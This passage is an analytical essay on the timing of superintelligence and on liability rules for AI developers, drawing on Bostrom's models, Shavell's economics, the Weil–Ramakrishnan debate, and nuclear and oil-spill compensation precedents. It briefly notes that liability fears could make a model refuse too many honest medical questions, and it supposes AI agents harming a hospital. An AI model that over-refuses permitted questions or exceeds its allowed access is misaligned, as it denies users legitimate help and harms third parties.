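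His simplest model considers only how long people now alive can expect to live. Without superintelligence, they have 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which implies an average of 1,400 more years. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If people could expect only 60 more years, the limit would be 33%.

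The choice is rarely between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom also models how long to wait while safety research reduces the danger. Each year of waiting lowers the chance of catastrophe, but some people die in the meantime. If research removes 10% of the remaining danger each year, life expectancy in his model is longest if the launch happens as soon as the chance of killing everyone falls to about 19%. That takes a little over nine years if the chance starts at 50%, and eight months if it starts at 20%.

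That threshold is so high partly because Bostrom simplifies. To get an average of 40 remaining years, he gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year. But 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population, because most people now alive will die decades from now. With the actual death rate in the formula, the threshold falls from 19% to roughly 6%. A 6% chance of killing everyone is still shocking, but the case for hurrying is weaker than the 19% threshold made it seem.

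One can do a similar calculation for an actual proposal. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. If it would otherwise arrive in 2030, about 620 million people would die during the delay, or 7.6% of the people alive today. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, the delay would save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about eight percentage points. No one knows whether a ten-year delay would lower it that much.

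Delay harms some people more than others. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so an early launch suits them better than it suits the young and comfortable. An 80-year-old with heart failure did not agree to a pause, so people who favour restraint owe her a justification, just as people who favour a launch owe one to the girl in Azerbaijan.

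But her claim is probably weaker. Most people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save someone, and a developer that waits does not cause anyone's heart disease. The surgical comparison also leaves out the patient's right to refuse. A surgeon may offer a risky operation to a dying patient, but may not operate on a whole ward without consent, even if the average patient would live longer. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, aged 58, sees AI as a threat to his chances of reaching 65. Given present circumstances, he finds the case for speeding up "abhorrent".

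Bostrom's models leave out the future generations that extinction would prevent from existing, and he says that the models do not by themselves support any particular policy. In a discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on the web forum LessWrong, he added that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct approach. He finds that the optimal wait is longer if people value their next ten years more than ten years in the distant future, or if other medical advances slow ageing first. He advises building the system quickly and then pausing before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause would last months or perhaps a few years, and researchers could use it to test the actual system.

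### When others do not do their part

A pause works better if everyone joins it, and some won't. Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem in connection with rescue and aid. Murphy (1993), in *The demands of beneficence*, proposes that each person must do as much good as would be required if everyone complied, and no more, even when others ignore their duty. Murphy (2000), in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, argues that asking for more is unfair to the people who already do their part.

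*Fair shares and others responsibilities* (2008) objects that if helpers should not suffer because other people behave badly, neither should those who need the help, who usually have far more to lose.

Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, tests the idea with a case in which six children are drowning and three swimmers could help. Each swimmer can easily save two children and could manage three, but two of the swimmers do nothing. On Murphy's view, the third may stop after saving two, even if another child is within reach. Finley thinks she must save a third child, and that the other two swimmers have committed two wrongs by abandoning the children and dumping their burden on her.

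Something similar happened in the Mediterranean after a boat carrying about 500 migrants sank off Lampedusa in 2013. Italy launched a naval rescue programme, which Finley credits with saving some 200,000 people in a year, and then asked the rest of the European Union to share the cost. The EU replaced the programme with one that critics said concentrated on border control, and thousands of people have continued to die or go missing each year.

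Finley does not say how much of the shirkers' share the willing must take on, but he describes two views of how the unfairness matters. Horton thinks a helper's objection to doing more grows with each extra burden and can eventually outweigh the duty. Karnein thinks the unfairness never reduces the duty but does increase what the shirkers owe the helper. *The limits of nonideal duties* defends Murphy's view, arguing that on one reading it can require as much as the alternative, and that it also explains where our duties end, which its opponents tend to leave out.

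Suppose three developers each ought to contribute $2 billion to shared research on securing AI models, but two pay nothing. Murphy would ask the third for only $2 billion. Finley would ask it for more if it could afford more, and would let it demand the excess back from the others. Finley's answer seems better here, since the people the research would protect did not choose which companies would cooperate.

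Murphy's limit applies to duties to help others, but a developer's duty to test its own model is mostly a duty not to endanger people. A person may not drive drunk just because other drivers do. Similarly, a developer isn't justified in testing its own model less because its rivals test theirs badly, even if it has paid its full share of the joint research.

### Should the careful developer stay in the race?

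Some people argue that a careful developer should stay at the frontier because less careful ones will not stop. Bostrom lists work shifting to "less scrupulous actors" among the ways a pause could go wrong. This is a reason to build a system in the first place, unlike the excuse that someone else would have built the same one.

Murphy's view gives the argument little support. If every developer did its part, they would all slow down, so a careful developer's fair share is to slow down. Even if the others race, it has no further duty to join them.

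The view that the willing must take up the slack fits better, because the reckless developers have left a danger that someone needs to reduce. But Finley's swimmer makes the extra effort herself, while a developer that stays in the race earns revenue and puts part of the extra risk on people who have no stake in the company. The developer would come closer to saving the third child by spending more of its own money on safety research or sharing its methods with rivals for free.

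Staying in the race may also make things worse. Suppose a reckless developer's system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful developer's has a 4% chance. If both release their systems and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 13.6%, compared with 10% if only the reckless developer releases. To offset the risk it adds, the careful developer would have to reduce its rival's risk to 6.25%, for example by developing safety methods that the rival adopts, or it could persuade a government to block the rival's release. If its presence instead makes the rival hurry, the total risk is even higher than 13.6%.

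A careful developer might also get far enough ahead to use some of its lead to pause and take extra precautions. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that the leader is currently a few months ahead. The argument therefore works only for a developer willing to use up its lead. A developer that would never fall behind for the sake of safety is racing for the same reasons as everyone else, so a developer's conditions for pausing matter.

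Even if a developer is right to stay at the frontier because doing so makes the world safer, it would still owe something to the people it puts at risk. In a similar case from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a locked cabin and burns the furniture to keep warm. The hiker does nothing wrong, but should still pay the owner for the furniture.

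## Economic models of who should bear liability

The hiker in the blizzard owes the cabin's owner for the furniture because it belonged to the owner. Economists are more interested in how the prospect of paying affects what the next hiker does. They compare liability rules by adding up what people gain from an activity, then subtracting the harm it causes and the cost of preventing that harm. By this measure, a company that did nothing wrong may have to pay if holding it liable leads to better decisions.

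### Care and quantity

Anyone who runs a risky business chooses how careful to be and how much business to do. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, shows that negligence and strict liability can both lead the business to take proper care, but only strict liability also makes it account for the added harm it causes by expanding.

Suppose a company rents out AI agents that chase unpaid invoices, and the harm they do falls on outsiders. The company can test each agent thoroughly, briefly or not at all.

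| Testing per agent | Cost of testing | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Company's cost under strict liability | Company's cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | €1,000 | €1,000 | €1,000 | €1,000 |
| Brief | €300 | €400 | €700 | €700 | €300 |
| Thorough | €600 | €300 | €900 | €900 | €600 |

Brief testing is best for society, because thorough testing costs another €300 and prevents only €100 more harm. Under strict liability, the company pays for both the testing and any harm, so it also chooses brief testing. Under negligence, a court that knows these figures will treat brief testing as reasonable care, so the company tests briefly, pays €300 and owes nothing for accidents.

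But each briefly tested agent still does €400 of harm on average. If renting out one more agent would earn the company €500 before testing costs, it will do so under negligence, because it pays only the €300 for testing. Society loses €200, since testing and harm together cost €700. Under strict liability the company would pay the full €700, so it would not rent out that agent.

Shavell (2005) formalises the argument in *Liability for Accidents*. Let *x* be spending on care per unit of activity, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident, *h* the harm, *z* the amount of activity and *b*(*z*) the benefit to the injurer. Social welfare is *b*(*z*) − *z*(*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*), which an injurer under strict liability maximises. Under negligence, an injurer who takes the proper care *x*\* maximises *b*(*z*) − *zx*\*. It expands until the benefit from the last unit falls to *x*\*, but the social optimum is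 where that benefit equals *x*\* + *p*(*x*\*)*h*. The difference, *p*(*x*\*)*h*, is the expected harm per unit that remains despite proper care. If good testing removed nearly all the danger from AI, the choice of rule would hardly affect how much AI companies build, but the choice matters more when more danger remains after the best known precautions.

Negligence also leads customers to buy too much, because prices leave out harm that careful sellers don't have to pay for. In Shavell's example, careful taxi drivers owe nothing to the pedestrians they injure, so fares don't include the cost of the injuries and people take too many taxis. An AI subscription is likewise too cheap if its price leaves out the cost of harm to hospitals. If the customers were the victims and knew the risk, they would count it as part of the price and would not buy too much under negligence.

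The models also cover victims who could have protected themselves, such as a hospital that leaves an old password in a shared file. Under strict liability, the hospital would have no reason to change the password if the company always paid, so Shavell adds a defence for cases where the victim was careless. Even then, the hospital has no reason to limit how much it exposes itself to agents. He proves that no rule based only on the harm and on each side's care can lead both sides to choose the right level of activity, because each would have to bear the entire loss. Making the company pay the state while the hospital bears its own loss would be efficient, but it would leave the hospital's €10 million loss uncompensated.

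A court applying strict liability only has to measure the harm, while a court applying negligence must also work out how much testing was worthwhile and how much the company did. Courts leave some kinds of care out of the negligence standard because they can't observe them. Shavell gives the example of how often a driver checks the mirror, and for an AI company it might be how attentively engineers read an agent's logs. Strict liability encourages this kind of care too, because the company pays for the harm that results from neglecting it.

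### Is releasing a model careless?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, uses the distinction between care and quantity to argue for strict liability for frontier AI. He argues that if a harm comes from behaviour that no one yet knows how to predict or prevent, a court applying negligence could not identify a precaution the developer failed to take, and would not review the decision to build the system.

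Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that this misdescribes negligence law, because releasing a model despite a large remaining danger is itself careless in the ordinary sense. American courts have accepted that a drug company can be negligent simply for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. Lord Reid, a judge in Britain's House of Lords, said much the same in 1951 about playing cricket on a ground where the game was bound to endanger people. Ramakrishnan also looked for an AI developer that had defended itself in court by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's behaviour, and found none.

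He seems to be right about the decision whether to release a dangerous model. But he accepts that courts seldom question how much a careful driver drives, and they may be equally reluctant to say that a company should have run ten thousand agents instead of a million. Weil's argument is stronger for these decisions about scale.

### When the company cannot pay

In the models so far, the company can pay for any harm it causes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studies companies that are "judgment-proof", meaning they can't pay the damages a court could order.

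Suppose a developer has $20 billion and a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but a court cannot collect more than the developer has, so the expected payment is $2 million. The developer has no financial reason to spend $3 million on removing the risk, and it will take on projects that it would drop if it had to bear the full loss.

Shavell finds that limited assets weaken strict liability more than negligence. Extra care only makes a payment less likely under strict liability, whereas a company that meets the legal standard under negligence pays nothing, which can be worth a good deal even if its assets are limited. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion and no safety programme has a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm.

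| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Cost plus expected payment under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is by far the best for society, but under strict liability the developer saves money by choosing the basic one. If courts treated the advanced programme as reasonable care, negligence would lead to a safer choice, since the developer could spend $50 million and owe nothing. But if courts required the comprehensive programme, the developer would still choose the basic one, because its expected cost would be $60 million rather than $200 million. The developer would comply only if it had more than $30 billion in assets, whereas under strict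 liability it would choose the comprehensive programme only if it had more than $37.5 billion. Negligence therefore improves safety over a certain range of wealth, but a company far enough below that range ignores both rules. Ramakrishnan is more optimistic, provided that courts reward partial improvements in safety.

Even this limited advantage depends on Shavell's assumption that care takes effort but does not reduce the money available for damages. He made the assumption for convenience and thought it unimportant. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that when care costs money, strict liability produces more care than negligence does. If a company expects a bad accident to take everything it owns, any money it spends on safety is money it would have lost anyway in that accident. AI developers mostly pay for care in money, through salaries and computing time, so Shavell's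 ranking may not apply to them.

Insurance could cover harms that companies can't pay for themselves, but those companies have little reason to buy it. Someone with $30,000 who might owe $100,000 would spend seven-tenths of the premium covering losses they would never have to pay. Making insurance compulsory by law works well if the insurer can see how careful the company is and set the premium accordingly. If the insurer can't, compulsory insurance may make things worse. Shavell imagines an electricity company with $200 million that must buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. The company might have trained its operators properly if its own money were at risk, but may not do so if the insurer would pay for an accident.

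A government could instead admit only companies rich enough to pay for the harm they might cause. Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this can keep out companies that ought to take part, such as one that could easily pay for the average harm it causes but not for the worst case. Requiring enough assets to cover a $1 trillion catastrophe would exclude almost every company in the world. Courts could also hold a company's parent or shareholders liable. That reduces risk only if they have their own money at stake and some control over what the company does, which is more likely for a large investor with a board seat than for someone who owns ten shares.

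### Charging for the catastrophe in advance

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil thinks most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes after which compensation would not be feasible. He therefore wants courts to charge companies for that risk earlier, by awarding punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) in smaller accidents that the companies can pay for.

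Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a $100 million accident and a 0.01% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, after which nobody could collect damages. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $100 million. A court can charge for that risk only if the smaller accident happens, which has a 1% chance, so it must charge a hundred times as much, or $10 billion. Adding the $100 million for the accident itself brings damages to $10.1 billion. Before any accident, the company expects to pay 1% of that, or $101 million, which equals the expected harm from both events.

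The developer can cover the damages only if smaller accidents are common enough. With a 0.1% chance of the smaller accident, damages would have to be $100.1 billion, and the $20 billion developer would again be judgment-proof. Some catastrophes might also happen without any related accidents beforehand.

American law is a large obstacle to Weil's scheme. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. Weil's example needs $10 billion in punitive damages on top of $100 million in ordinary damages, a ratio of 100 to one. At nine to one, a court could add only $900 million. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the case. Nearly all of Weil's $10 billion is for risk to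 such people.

Nobody knows the probabilities either. The punitive part of the award would be $100 billion if the court put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, but $1 billion if it used 0.001%. Each side in a lawsuit could probably find an expert to support the estimate that favors it.

The company might also prevent the small accident and leave the catastrophe as likely as before. Suppose it halves the chance of the $100 million accident. If the award stays at $10.1 billion, the company saves $50.5 million in expected damages by preventing $500,000 of expected harm. A court that knew the new probability would raise the award to $20.1 billion and remove nearly all of that saving, but it would have to estimate the odds of accidents that mostly never happened. Weil concedes this danger in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He wants the formula to give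 heavy weight to how much the risk of catastrophe falls when a company reduces the risk of the smaller accident. A company whose agent broke into a hospital would then pay large punitive damages if better control of agents would also make a catastrophe less likely, and small ones if it would have little effect on that risk. This correction is sensible, but it adds another estimate that experts could dispute.

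In the same post, Weil writes that most objections to his proposals come from people who doubt either the catastrophic risk or the politics. Ramakrishnan is an exception, since he takes the risk of biological catastrophe seriously and still prefers negligence.

### Several companies, one loss

When several companies contribute to a harm, the law also needs a rule for dividing the damages among them. Suppose the harm is $9 billion and a court assigns 60% of the fault to a deployer, 30% to a developer and 10% to a cloud host, but the deployer is bankrupt and pays nothing.

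| Rule | Victim recovers | Developer pays | Host pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $3.6 billion | $2.7 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Joint and several, with the host owing only its own share | $9 billion | $8.1 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Joint and several, with the bankrupt share divided by fault | $9 billion | $6.75 billion | $2.25 billion |

Under several liability, each party owes only its own share, so the victim bears the deployer's unpaid $5.4 billion. Under joint and several liability, the solvent companies bear that loss. Either the company the victim sued bears all of it, as in the hospital example earlier, or the companies divide it in proportion to their fault, here three to one.

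Joint liability gives the developer a reason to choose its customers carefully. If it may have to pay for a reckless deployer, it can refuse to sell to that deployer, restrict what the agent may do or insist on proof of insurance. But the deployer's incentives do not improve, since it goes bankrupt either way. And a developer with little control over its customers may stop serving small ones. Ramakrishnan makes a similar point about strict liability, using the example of a university that adapts a model to diagnose rare diseases and does it badly. If the developer had to pay for mistakes it had no reason to expect, it might refuse to share its models with universities. Joint liability therefore works best where the richer company can supervise the poorer one cheaply.

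Sometimes the victim cannot tell which company caused the harm. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the plaintiff said she had developed tumours because her mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone, during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made the drug, and after so many years she could not identify which one had supplied her mother's. The California Supreme Court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES sold. Each would owe damages in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it had not made the drug her mother took.

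Market-share liability made sense for the drug DES because every company used the same formula, so sales were a fair measure of the danger each had created. It fits less well when a fraud victim cannot tell which voice-cloning tool the fraudster used, because AI models differ a great deal in their safeguards, and a free model that anyone can copy has no sales to count. The rule also weakens the incentive to prevent harm. If a company with 20% of the market prevents $100 million of harm, its own liability falls by only $20 million, and its rivals save the rest. Market-share liability makes more sense as a last resort for compensating victims than as a way to make models safer.

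A rule called channelling puts all liability for an accident on one party and frees the others. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Cristian Trout (2024) borrows the idea from nuclear power and proposes that developers of frontier models bear limited, strict and exclusive liability for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Victims would not have to prove fault or work out whom to sue. Developers would have to carry insurance, and insurers could calculate the most they might have to pay because liability would be capped. Trout expects insurers to study the risks, monitor developers and press for stricter regulation, since they would lose money on accidents.

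Exclusive liability saves the cost of several companies insuring against the same accident and suing each other. But it would let the deployer in the invented case hand out passwords without worrying about a lawsuit. The developer could use its contract to control the deployer, but a developer has no such contract when anyone can download its model. The ceiling also brings back part of the judgment-proof problem. If it were $20 billion, the developer's expected payment for the $1 trillion catastrophe would still be $2 million. Trout's scheme would probably compensate victims of a $10 billion accident better than Weil's, because the insurance would already be in place, but it would do less to prevent a much larger disaster.

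### Paying for all the harm and earning part of the benefit

The main economic objection to strict liability is that AI developers don't capture all the value their models create for other people. Suppose a medical feature would earn a developer $10 million and give patients another $100 million in better health, while causing $15 million of harm through mistakes that nobody could reasonably avoid. Society would gain $95 million overall. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $5 million by offering the feature, so it would drop it. Under negligence, the developer would owe nothing because releasing the feature is reasonable, so it would release it.

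Ramakrishnan thinks this happens in many small decisions. A developer that must pay whenever someone misuses information about medicine doses will make its model refuse too many honest questions. In another of his examples, a model teaches coding so well that a beginner learns to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet. He doubts that any court would make the developer pay just for teaching him.

Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, proposes charging companies for the harm they cause and subsidising them for the benefit they provide. Weil takes the same position on AI. In principle this accounts for both harm and benefit, but Ramakrishnan points out that the subsidy has to affect the particular decision. If the government gave the developer $20 million a year for doing useful research, the developer would keep the money and still drop the medical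 feature. The subsidy would have to depend on offering the feature, and an official would have to know how much each feature was worth. Ramakrishnan doubts that any legislature will set this up soon.

This is a good objection to strict liability for everything an AI model does. It is weaker against a rule limited to exceptionally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens, where the expected harm could far exceed the benefit. Ramakrishnan replies that such abilities are hard to define. The ability to find software flaws, for example, helps both attackers and defenders, so deciding whether a model with that ability is too dangerous to release requires weighing its risks and benefits, which courts already do in negligence cases. Shavell's article is also relevant because American courts usually reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Powerful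 AI could become common while remaining just as dangerous, and the usual test would then exclude it from strict liability.

### Should liability come first?

Ramakrishnan had earlier written with van der Merwe and Anderljung that tort law should play a subsidiary role in governing frontier AI. If they had to choose between the two, they would prefer regulation. They note that victims may never learn that an AI system was involved, that harms such as election interference are hard to address through a lawsuit, and that tort law may develop too slowly. They value liability mainly as a way to fill the gap until regulation arrives and to push companies to do more than it requires afterwards. Courts can adapt to new technology case by case, and an industry may find it harder to capture the courts of fifty states than one agency.

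Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability directly addresses the central problem that developers impose risks on others without having to pay for them. A regulator must know which precautions work before it can require them. Strict liability gives the developer, which usually knows more, a reason to find out for itself. Shavell's model gives Weil some support, since a company that only has to obey safety rules does not pay for the harm that remains and so may do too much of a dangerous activity.

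The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Van der Merwe and colleagues want to keep liability alongside regulation. Weil's plan, as described in a Harvard College (2026) talk announcement, includes insurance requirements that grow with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, and a government would have to measure those capabilities and enforce the requirements. The two sides mainly disagree about catastrophes that no company could pay for. Ordinary liability does little to prevent these without something like Weil's punitive damages, and American courts are unlikely to award damages on that scale. This makes van der Merwe and colleagues' position stronger for the transition, because liability can handle accidents with damages in the millions and perhaps the low billions, but anything much larger needs direct safety requirements.

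Liability can also discourage companies from looking for danger, because a developer that investigates a risk and writes it down creates evidence for the next plaintiff. Strict liability would only partly solve this. Plaintiffs would no longer need to prove carelessness, but Ramakrishnan notes that records of what managers knew would still matter for punitive damages. Weil's plan relies on large punitive damages, so it might give companies even more reason to keep quiet unless the formula for those damages ignored what they knew. Either way, a duty to test and report would do more good than changing the liability rule.

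### Assumptions about companies and courts

These are mathematical results, and nobody has tested them on frontier developers. Shavell's 1980 model assumes that courts cost nothing to run and that people care only about average gains and losses. It leaves out whether the outcome is fair. The basic model also assumes that courts set the standard of care correctly and that injurers know how likely an accident is.

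The last assumption is the most doubtful for AI. Suppose the true chance of a $10 billion accident is 1%, but five developers' estimates range from 0.1% to 5%. The developer with the highest estimate expects a cost of $500 million and the one with the lowest expects $10 million, so the one with the lowest is the most likely to release its model. Van der Merwe and colleagues call this a kind of "winner's curse", after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Raising damages wouldn't fix the problem, because a company that thinks the chance of an accident is zero expects to pay nothing, however high the damages are.

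Delay also weakens incentives. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a final judgment can take years or decades. A company that discounts future costs by 10% a year treats a $10 billion payment ten years from now as about $3.9 billion today, and managers who expect to have left by then may discount it further.

On the other hand, the models may understate how much companies fear lawsuits. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that the reputational damage from litigation deters companies more than the money they stand to lose. This gives negligence an advantage that Shavell's equations leave out. To prove carelessness, the hospital's lawyers would have to find out what the developer tested, what its engineers warned about and who overruled them, and all of that could come out in court. They would have less reason to investigate under strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness.

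## Precedents from nuclear power, oil, toxic waste and vaccines

Legislatures have already had to choose between deterring accidents and paying victims, and four of their choices have been in use for decades. These cover oil tankers and, in the United States, nuclear reactors, chemical dumps and childhood vaccines.

| Hazard | Who pays first | Who pays next | Who bears the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
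| Reactor accident | The operator's insurer, up to $500 million | All reactor owners, up to about $16 billion | Victims, unless Congress votes for more |
| Tanker spill | The shipowner's insurer, up to about $120 million | Companies that receive oil by sea, up to a total of about $270 million, or $1 billion in some countries | Victims or their government |
| Chemical dump | Anyone legally tied to the waste who can still pay | A federal trust fund | Taxpayers, and people living near sites that nobody has cleaned up |
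| Vaccine injury | A fund filled by a tax on each dose | The manufacturer, in the few kinds of lawsuit still allowed | The injured person |

Because these four cases were chosen selectively, they can show what is possible but not how likely it is. Asbestos has killed far more Americans than reactors, tanker spills and vaccines together, but a bill to create a national asbestos fund failed in the US Senate in 2006. Victims had to rely on ordinary lawsuits and whatever they could recover from dozens of bankrupt manufacturers.

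### Nuclear power

In the 1950s American companies were reluctant to build reactors, because one accident could have bankrupted them and insurers couldn't estimate the danger. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 reassured them by capping what they could owe. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes how operators originally bought $50 million to $65 million of private insurance and the federal government guaranteed a further layer of coverage. Starting in 1975, Congress replaced most of the federal guarantee with a charge on the industry.

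Each American nuclear reactor site now carries $500 million of private insurance, at an average premium of about $1.5 million a year, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the reactors. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion in total. A surcharge of up to 5% and the site's private insurance bring the money available to a little over $16 billion.

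A $10 billion accident would use up the $500 million policy and leave reactor owners to pay the other $9.5 billion, or $100 million per reactor. Owners on the other side of the country would pay as much as the one whose reactor failed. A $30 billion accident would exhaust the pool with nearly $14 billion still unpaid. Congress has committed to consider more relief in that case, but has not promised to provide it.

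An injured person may sue a pump manufacturer as well as the operator, but the operator's cover pays for whichever of them is liable, so the effect is close to channelling liability to the operator. The cover extends to accidents caused by theft or sabotage. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, take this as a precedent for AI. They argue that a developer that fails to secure its model should answer for the harm even if someone else misuses the model.

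The largest test came in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurance coverage was available by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. Insurance adjusters advanced families money for living expenses. The insurers also replaced lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families and later settled a class action over economic losses. The NRC reports that they paid about $71 million in total for claims and legal costs. This was less than the $140 million available in the first layer of insurance, so the other reactor owners paid nothing.

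People who blamed an illness on the accident did much worse. About 2,000 of them sued, and in 1996 a federal judge rejected the test cases because the plaintiffs couldn't show that they had received enough radiation to make them ill. The litigation ended in 2003. Illness claims were harder for insurers to check than hotel bills because doctors usually can't tell what caused a particular cancer.

Sharing the bill and a reputation gave reactor owners a reason to watch each other. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and passes on good practice. Few industry bodies have as much power over their members. Trout recounts that the institute once got a utility's chief executive fired by showing the board and the NRC the warnings he had ignored.

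Critics call the cap a subsidy, because reactor owners pay nothing for protection against claims above it. The subsidy is worth the expected damage above the cap, which depends on a probability that nobody knows well. An accident that cost the public $100 billion would exceed the cap by about $84 billion. The subsidy would then be worth $84,000 a year per reactor if each reactor's annual chance of such an accident is one in a million, or $8.4 million if it is one in 10,000, which is several times the premium for the first $500 million of coverage. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that the subsidy was worth about $600,000 a year per reactor, less than 1% of the cost of power from a new plant.

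Losses on that scale do happen. Japan's government puts the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident, including clean-up and decommissioning, at more than ¥20 trillion, or well over $100 billion. Trout, whose plan for AI follows the nuclear model, replies that bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay, so a cap set above its assets barely reduces what victims could recover from it. That is a fair defence of capping the company's liability, but it still leaves losses above the cap uncompensated.

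Pooling liability would be harder in AI than in nuclear power. If five frontier developers had to supply $15 billion among them, each would owe $3 billion, and the one that caused the accident might already be bankrupt. Even the nuclear pool depends on how many plants stay open. The Congressional Research Service (2018) counted 102 covered reactors, each liable for up to $121.3 million. The Congressional Research Service (2025) counted 95, and the pool had grown only because the maximum charge per reactor had risen.

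AI developers also have less reason to accept such a bargain, because they are already building without a cap on their liability. Reactor companies would not build without one, so they agreed to carry insurance and undergo inspection in return.

### Oil spills

When a tanker spills oil, the oil industry's customers share the cost with the shipowner. Treaties of 1969 and 1971 set up this system. Governments revised it in 1992 and run the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds), which pay when the shipowner's money is not enough.

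The treaty texts in the IOPC Funds' *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025) make the shipowner strictly liable, with a few exceptions such as acts of war. A ship carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil must have insurance, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. The owner's liability is capped at 4.51 million SDR for a ship of up to 5,000 tons, plus 631 SDR for each further ton, up to a maximum of 89.77 million SDR. (The SDR is the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, worth roughly $1.35.) The owner of a 50,000-ton tanker would owe at most about 32.9 million SDR, or $44 million. The cap does not apply if the owner caused the damage deliberately, or recklessly and knowing that it would probably happen.

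Victims can't sue the crew, the pilot, the charterer or the salvors unless those people were equally reckless. This again channels liability to the owner, but the owner can still sue the others afterwards to get its money back.

The second layer comes from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year. They pay by the tonne, whether or not any of the spilled oil was theirs. This applies the benefit principle, since the companies gain from the trade even though they did not sail the ship. The levy is small. According to the IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026), governments decided to collect £34.5 million, due by March 2026. Spread over the 1.43 billion tonnes received in 2024, that is roughly 2.4 pence a tonne. The Funds have paid £823 million in compensation since 1978. The third layer, which 34 countries have joined, raises the limit to about $1 billion, but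 no spill has needed it yet.

The second layer is most useful when the first is missing. In February 2024 a barge called the *Gulfstream* capsized off Tobago and spilled an estimated 4,652 tonnes of fuel oil. It had no insurer, and investigators still don't know who owned it. The authorities in Angola arrested the tug *Solo Creed* a few months later, but it escaped and has not been recaptured. By the end of 2025 the Fund had paid about 44 million Trinidad and Tobago dollars, or $6.5 million. No company in Trinidad and Tobago received enough oil in 2024 to owe a contribution, so importers elsewhere paid for the spill. A hospital harmed by an anonymous copy of an open AI model would be in a similar position, but no such fund exists for it.

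The system can also handle many small claims. After the *Princess Empress* sank in the Philippines in 2023, more than 40,000 people and organisations filed claims, most of them in the fishing industry. By the end of 2025, nearly 37,000 claims had led to a payment.

The oil spill compensation scheme did badly after the *Prestige* broke up off Spain in 2002. The insurer's share was €22.8 million and the limit for both layers together was €171.5 million, which covered only 15.22% of the losses (IOPC Funds, 2022). The Spanish government then passed decrees to compensate victims in full (IOPC Funds, 2018), so Spanish taxpayers covered the rest.

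Spain tried to recover the money in court. A judgment summarised in the CMI Database, a collection of maritime rulings, removed the cap on the shipowner's liability and held its insurer liable for up to $1 billion. A later ruling awarded the Spanish state €1.6 billion, according to Euronews' *Prestige oil spill court awards Spain 1.6 billion euros in damages* (2017). But the insurer contested its liability in the English courts for years, so the award was worth less than €1.6 billion.

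Victims of the oil tanker *Erika*, which sank off Brittany in 1999, fared better under a similar limit. The IOPC Funds' *Incidents 2009* (2010) puts the maximum compensation at €184.8 million. The French state and the oil company Total, which had chartered the ship, agreed to be paid last, and from 2003 the Fund could pay everyone else in full. An AI fund could copy this rule by paying households and small hospitals before governments and large companies. In 2012 France's highest court held Total liable too, finding that it had been reckless.

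For environmental damage, the treaty covers only lost profit, such as a hotel's losses from empty rooms, and reasonable restoration work. It provides no compensation for the deaths of seabirds.

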